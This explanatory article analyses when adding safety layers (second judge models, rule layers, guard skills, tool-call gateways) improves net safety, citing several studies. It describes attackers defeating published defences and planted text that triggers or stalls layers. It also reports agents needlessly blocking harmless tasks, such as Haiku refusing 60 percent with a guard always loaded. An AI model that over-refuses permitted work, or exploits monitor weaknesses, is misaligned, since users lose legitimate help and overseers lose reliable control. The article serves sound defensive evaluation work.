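The rule layer's advantage depends on assuming that both layers block 1 percent of harmless actions, which Yang's results don't support. Adding Haiku to Opus would flag another 0.5 to 4.7 percent of harmless actions, while adding the rules would flag at least another 6.5 percent. At those rates, the rule layer improves safety only if the harm from a wrong block is less than about 1.4 units, while the limit for Haiku is between 1.1 and 10 units. Either layer could therefore be the better choice. Some of the harmless actions were deliberately hard, so both layers would probably raise fewer false alarms in ordinary work.

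### When the answer flips

The share of harmful requests affects the result more than any plausible difference between the layers. The next table varies that share and keeps the other assumptions, including the 1 percent rate of wrong blocks.

| Share of requests that are harmful | Second judge improves safety if B is below | Rule layer improves safety if B is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
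| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 53 | 92 |
| 1 in 100 | 535 | 929 |

If a wrong block counts as a loss of 2 units, the second judge improves safety only when more than about 1 request in 27,000 is harmful. So the same judge could improve safety on a public service that attracts attackers but lower it in an internal tool for vetted staff.

Rare failures can also turn a layer's net benefit into a net loss. With B at 2 and the original share of harmful requests, the second judge saves 0.033 units per request. That saving would disappear if the judge's own failures caused one extra harm per 300,000 requests, with each harm as bad as a miss. The rule layer saves 0.072 units per request, which would disappear at one such harm per 140,000 requests or so. A test of a few thousand requests would probably not reveal failures this rare in either layer.

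Growth in exposure matters much more for the weaker layer, the second judge. With B still at 2, a 63 percent increase in exposure would cancel the second judge's benefit, but exposure would have to grow about 6.5 times to cancel the benefit of the rule layer.

### Measured terms and guesses

A developer can measure M, c and f by running the old and new systems on the same labelled examples. The results are uncertain, since the rule layer's joint miss rate rests on only seven actions. They also depend on how the developer runs the test. When Yang gave judges 100 actions one at a time instead of in batches of ten, 10 to 16 percent of the verdicts changed.

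The share of harmful requests is harder to estimate. If 1 in 10,000 is harmful, somebody would have to read 100,000 requests to find about ten, and might not recognise them, because a poisoner and a pharmacist can ask the same question.

H and B are mostly judgments. If V is 0, the developer needs to know only their ratio. The developer could learn something about B by asking a sample of blocked users what they did next. It could estimate part of V by slowing down, overloading or disconnecting the layer in a test, but this would cover only the failures that somebody had thought of.

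The calculation can be useful even when these terms are guesses. If a layer improves safety for any B below 500 and the most pessimistic estimate of B is 20, the developer can add it without knowing B precisely. If the limit is instead 5 and estimates run from 1 to 20, the developer needs better evidence about wrong blocks before deciding.

### How attackers change the terms

A developer measures c against known attacks, but c falls as attackers learn what the layer misses. Yang cites Nasr and colleagues (2025) and Zhan and colleagues (2025), who defeated published defences by designing attacks specifically against them. In the example with B at 2, the second judge catches about half of the first judge's misses and has to catch at least 19 percent of them to improve safety. If attackers also learned to cause 0.02 units of harm per request by exploiting the second judge, it would have to catch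 38 percent.

V may look like zero at launch because nobody has searched for a way to exploit the layer. Anthropic's test string was a convenience for developers until other people started putting it in web pages and malware. Planted text can also raise f. A layer can therefore pass the test when the developer adds it and fail a year later, even if the developer has changed nothing. To notice this, the developer has to repeat the calculation with new attacks, including some that try to trigger or stall the layer.

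A strong layer can also discourage attackers from trying. This would lower x below 1 and make the layer more valuable than you would expect from its catch rate.

### A guard instruction loaded every time

Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) measured a tradeoff of this kind in *OpenSkillRisk*. They collected 263 risky skills (packages of instructions and code that teach an agent to do a particular job) from public marketplaces and gave agents an ordinary task to do with each one in a sandbox. Then they wrote a guard skill, a set of instructions for recognising such risks, and tested it on four models.

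When agents could choose whether to load the guard, the average rate of unsafe actions fell only from 34 to 31 percent, because an agent had to suspect a risk before consulting the guard. Loading the guard every time lowered the rate to 18 percent. But on 40 harmless skills, agents unnecessarily blocked an average of 22.50 percent of tasks when the guard was always loaded, compared with 1.88 percent when it was optional.

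Models vary widely around the average. The last column below applies the inequality to the change from optional to automatic loading, assuming 1 percent of the skills people use are risky.

| Model | Unsafe actions, optional → always | Harmless tasks blocked, optional → always | How many times worse than a wrong block an unsafe action must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43% → 22% | 0% → 5% | 24 |
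| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30% → 14% | 2.5% → 17.5% | 98 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 35% → 28% | 0% → 7.5% | 109 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% → 7% | 5% → 60% | 596 |
| Average | 31% → 18% | 1.88% → 22.50% | 158 |

The 1 percent is a rough figure based on the marketplaces, where the researchers' filters flagged 1,799 of 175,891 skills as risky candidates. The share among the skills people install could be quite different.

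Leaking a password could easily be 24 times worse than an unnecessary refusal, so loading the guard every time looks sensible for Gemini 3 Flash. That is much harder to justify for Haiku, which blocked three-fifths of the harmless tasks. Haiku also used 43 percent fewer tokens with the guard always loaded, because it abandoned so many tasks. A company that looked only at unsafe actions and computing costs would have concluded that the guard worked best on Haiku.

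These tests are small. Each harmless task counts for 2.5 percentage points, and Liu and colleagues ran each task once per model. They also based the guard on the benchmark's own list of attack types, so it may do worse against other risks. They give no rate of unnecessary blocking without the guard, so some of the 1.88 percent may come from the models themselves.

### Scores that combine security and usefulness

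Several other research teams now report a defence's drawbacks along with what it stops. *SoK* (2025), a study of how to evaluate jailbreak guardrails, proposed measuring attack success, added time and memory, and the effect on harmless requests. Some later work combines such measures in one score, which requires deciding how much each kind of error matters.

*Trust No Tool* (2026) makes that decision explicit. If a is the percentage of malicious tool calls that a guard accepts, r is the percentage of normal calls it rejects, and ρ is the relative cost of accepting a malicious call, its score simplifies to

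100 − (0.5 + ρ) · a − 1.5 · r

with a minimum of 0. A guard that rejects everything scores 0, and so does one that accepts everything if ρ is at least 0.5.

The formula doesn't include the share of calls that are malicious, so the score reflects net safety only if ρ accounts for that share. In the example with B at 2, ρ would have to be 0.25, or about 7 if harmful requests were ten times as common. A ranking of guards based on one value of ρ may therefore be wrong for a service with a different share of malicious calls.

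*ATrust* (2026) instead calculates how far a defence is from the ideal of stopping every attack and completing every task. By this measure, a defence that lets 10 percent of attacks succeed but completes every task is as good as one that stops every attack but fails 10 percent of tasks. The measure is simple, but few services would value those two failures equally.

Measuring attack success and task completion together exposes guards that stop attacks mainly by preventing intended tasks from being completed. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) found this pattern in guards that could only allow or block. Its own guard, which chose among three responses, allowed more of the intended tasks to be completed while keeping attack success low.

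*Kairos* (2026) enforces security at the boundary between an agent and the rest of the system. In the developers' own tests, attack success fell from 47.0 to 2.7 percent, and the agent completed 85.1 percent of harmless tasks, compared with 82.7 percent without the defence. But on more open-ended tasks, it completed only 37.1 percent while under attack, compared with 55.5 percent for an undefended agent.

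A new layer should also be compared with a stricter setting on an existing one, since either may wrongly block more content. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) compared an input filter alone with the same kind of filter plus a review of selected answers, after adjusting both to refuse about the same share of harmless requests. The review added little, and the small benefit didn't appear consistently on held-out data. The main measure was whether the user received an answer, harmful or not, so the test may have missed some of the review's value.

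### Testing a layer by removing it

Switching a layer off and counting the additional misses can give a misleading value for c when the layer receives only the cases that earlier layers couldn't settle. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, demonstrated this on Barbican, their group's gateway for checking agents' tool calls. They ran it on 25,000 prompts, half of them malicious. Earlier stages sent 7,453 uncertain prompts to a small classifier called the arbitrator.

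| Change to the arbitrator | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Switched off, with its prompts passed on as allowed | 674 |
| Switched off, with its prompts left unresolved | 135 |
| Switched off, using the gateway's normal fallback | 12 |
| Left on, but every verdict changed to "malicious" | 12 |
| Left on, but every verdict changed to "harmless" | 140 |

The first test overstates the arbitrator's value because it also removed the gateway's rule for blocking unresolved prompts. Of the 674 decisions that changed, 673 got worse. Holding the arbitrator's verdict constant keeps the rest of the system in place, and this showed that the arbitrator could affect at most 152 decisions, all of them about attacks. A constant verdict of "malicious" corrected 12 decisions and spoiled none, so on this benchmark the arbitrator did slightly worse than always answering "malicious".

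Using a better classifier as the arbitrator hardly helped. About 97 percent of the prompts that reached the arbitrator were malicious, and the gateway's rules blocked nearly all of them even when the arbitrator classified them as harmless. When the researchers used a much stronger classifier, Prompt Guard 2, it correctly classified 202 prompts as harmless, but the gateway still blocked every one. At an earlier stage, the same classifier changed 1,015 decisions, caught more attacks and blocked fewer harmless prompts.

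Developers can easily overlook a layer that lowers net safety because they rarely run the test that would reveal it. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş examined 19 layered defences and found that 16 measured a layer's contribution by removing or isolating components. None held a layer's verdict fixed, and only one fully stated what happened to the prompts a removed layer would have received.

One proposal is to run the constant-verdict test automatically whenever the software changes. In a simulation with deliberate faults, the test detected every case in which the system had stopped acting on a classifier's "harmless" verdicts. Monitoring the classifier's accuracy detected none of these cases, because the classifier itself still worked. But accuracy monitoring was better at finding faults inside the classifier, so a developer would need both checks.

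### Narrower scope, different mechanisms and better logs

A developer can often improve a layer's net effect by applying it to fewer requests. Suppose 2 percent of an agent's actions can delete files or send data out, and these include 80 percent of the harmful ones. In the example with B at 2, applying the second judge only to those actions would give up a fifth of its protection but avoid 98 percent of its wrong blocks. The saving would rise from 0.033 to 0.042 units per request. Attackers would try to move their actions outside the judge's scope, so the developer should define the scope by what a tool can do rather than by the wording of the request.

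Changing the mechanism mainly affects c. Yang recommends shortlisting layers that work in different ways and then measuring the complete stack because, as with the rules for cloud services, you can't tell from a layer's own accuracy what it will add.

A developer can calculate these terms separately by logging which layer acted and why. In *NRT-Bench*, each of the ten layers records whether it allowed, changed or blocked an action, and why. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) describes a planned table of how much each layer contributes to each safety measure, but leaves the full set of one-at-a-time tests for future work.

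The log should also record which version of a model gave each verdict, because versions can differ greatly. When a "review" verdict counted as a catch, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of Yang's 560 dangerous actions and wrongly flagged 4 of 379 harmless ones. In a separate run, the older Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 but wrongly flagged 76. Differences in how Yang ran the tests may explain part of this gap.

A layer that prevents no misses can only add wrong blocks and new failures, so its developer should repair or retire it. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), the revised version of the seven-layer study by Alotaibi and colleagues, reports that the unprotected model refused 8 of 100 harmless prompts. With an added instruction that encouraged refusal, it refused 39, and with one of the probes, 26 went unanswered. Only one layer besides Llama Guard clearly reduced the main attack's success, so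 at least one of these two left more harmless prompts unanswered without clearly helping against that attack.

Before removing a layer, a developer should check whether the test resembles real use. When Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş ran Barbican on a separate set of prompts, fewer than half of those reaching the arbitrator were malicious. Prompt Guard 2 correctly labelled 114 prompts as harmless, but the gateway again blocked them all. In that setting, changing the rule that ignored Prompt Guard 2's labels might do more good than removing the classifier. The developer could run the new rule for a few weeks without enforcing it, record which requests it would have released, and have someone check a sample of them for attacks.
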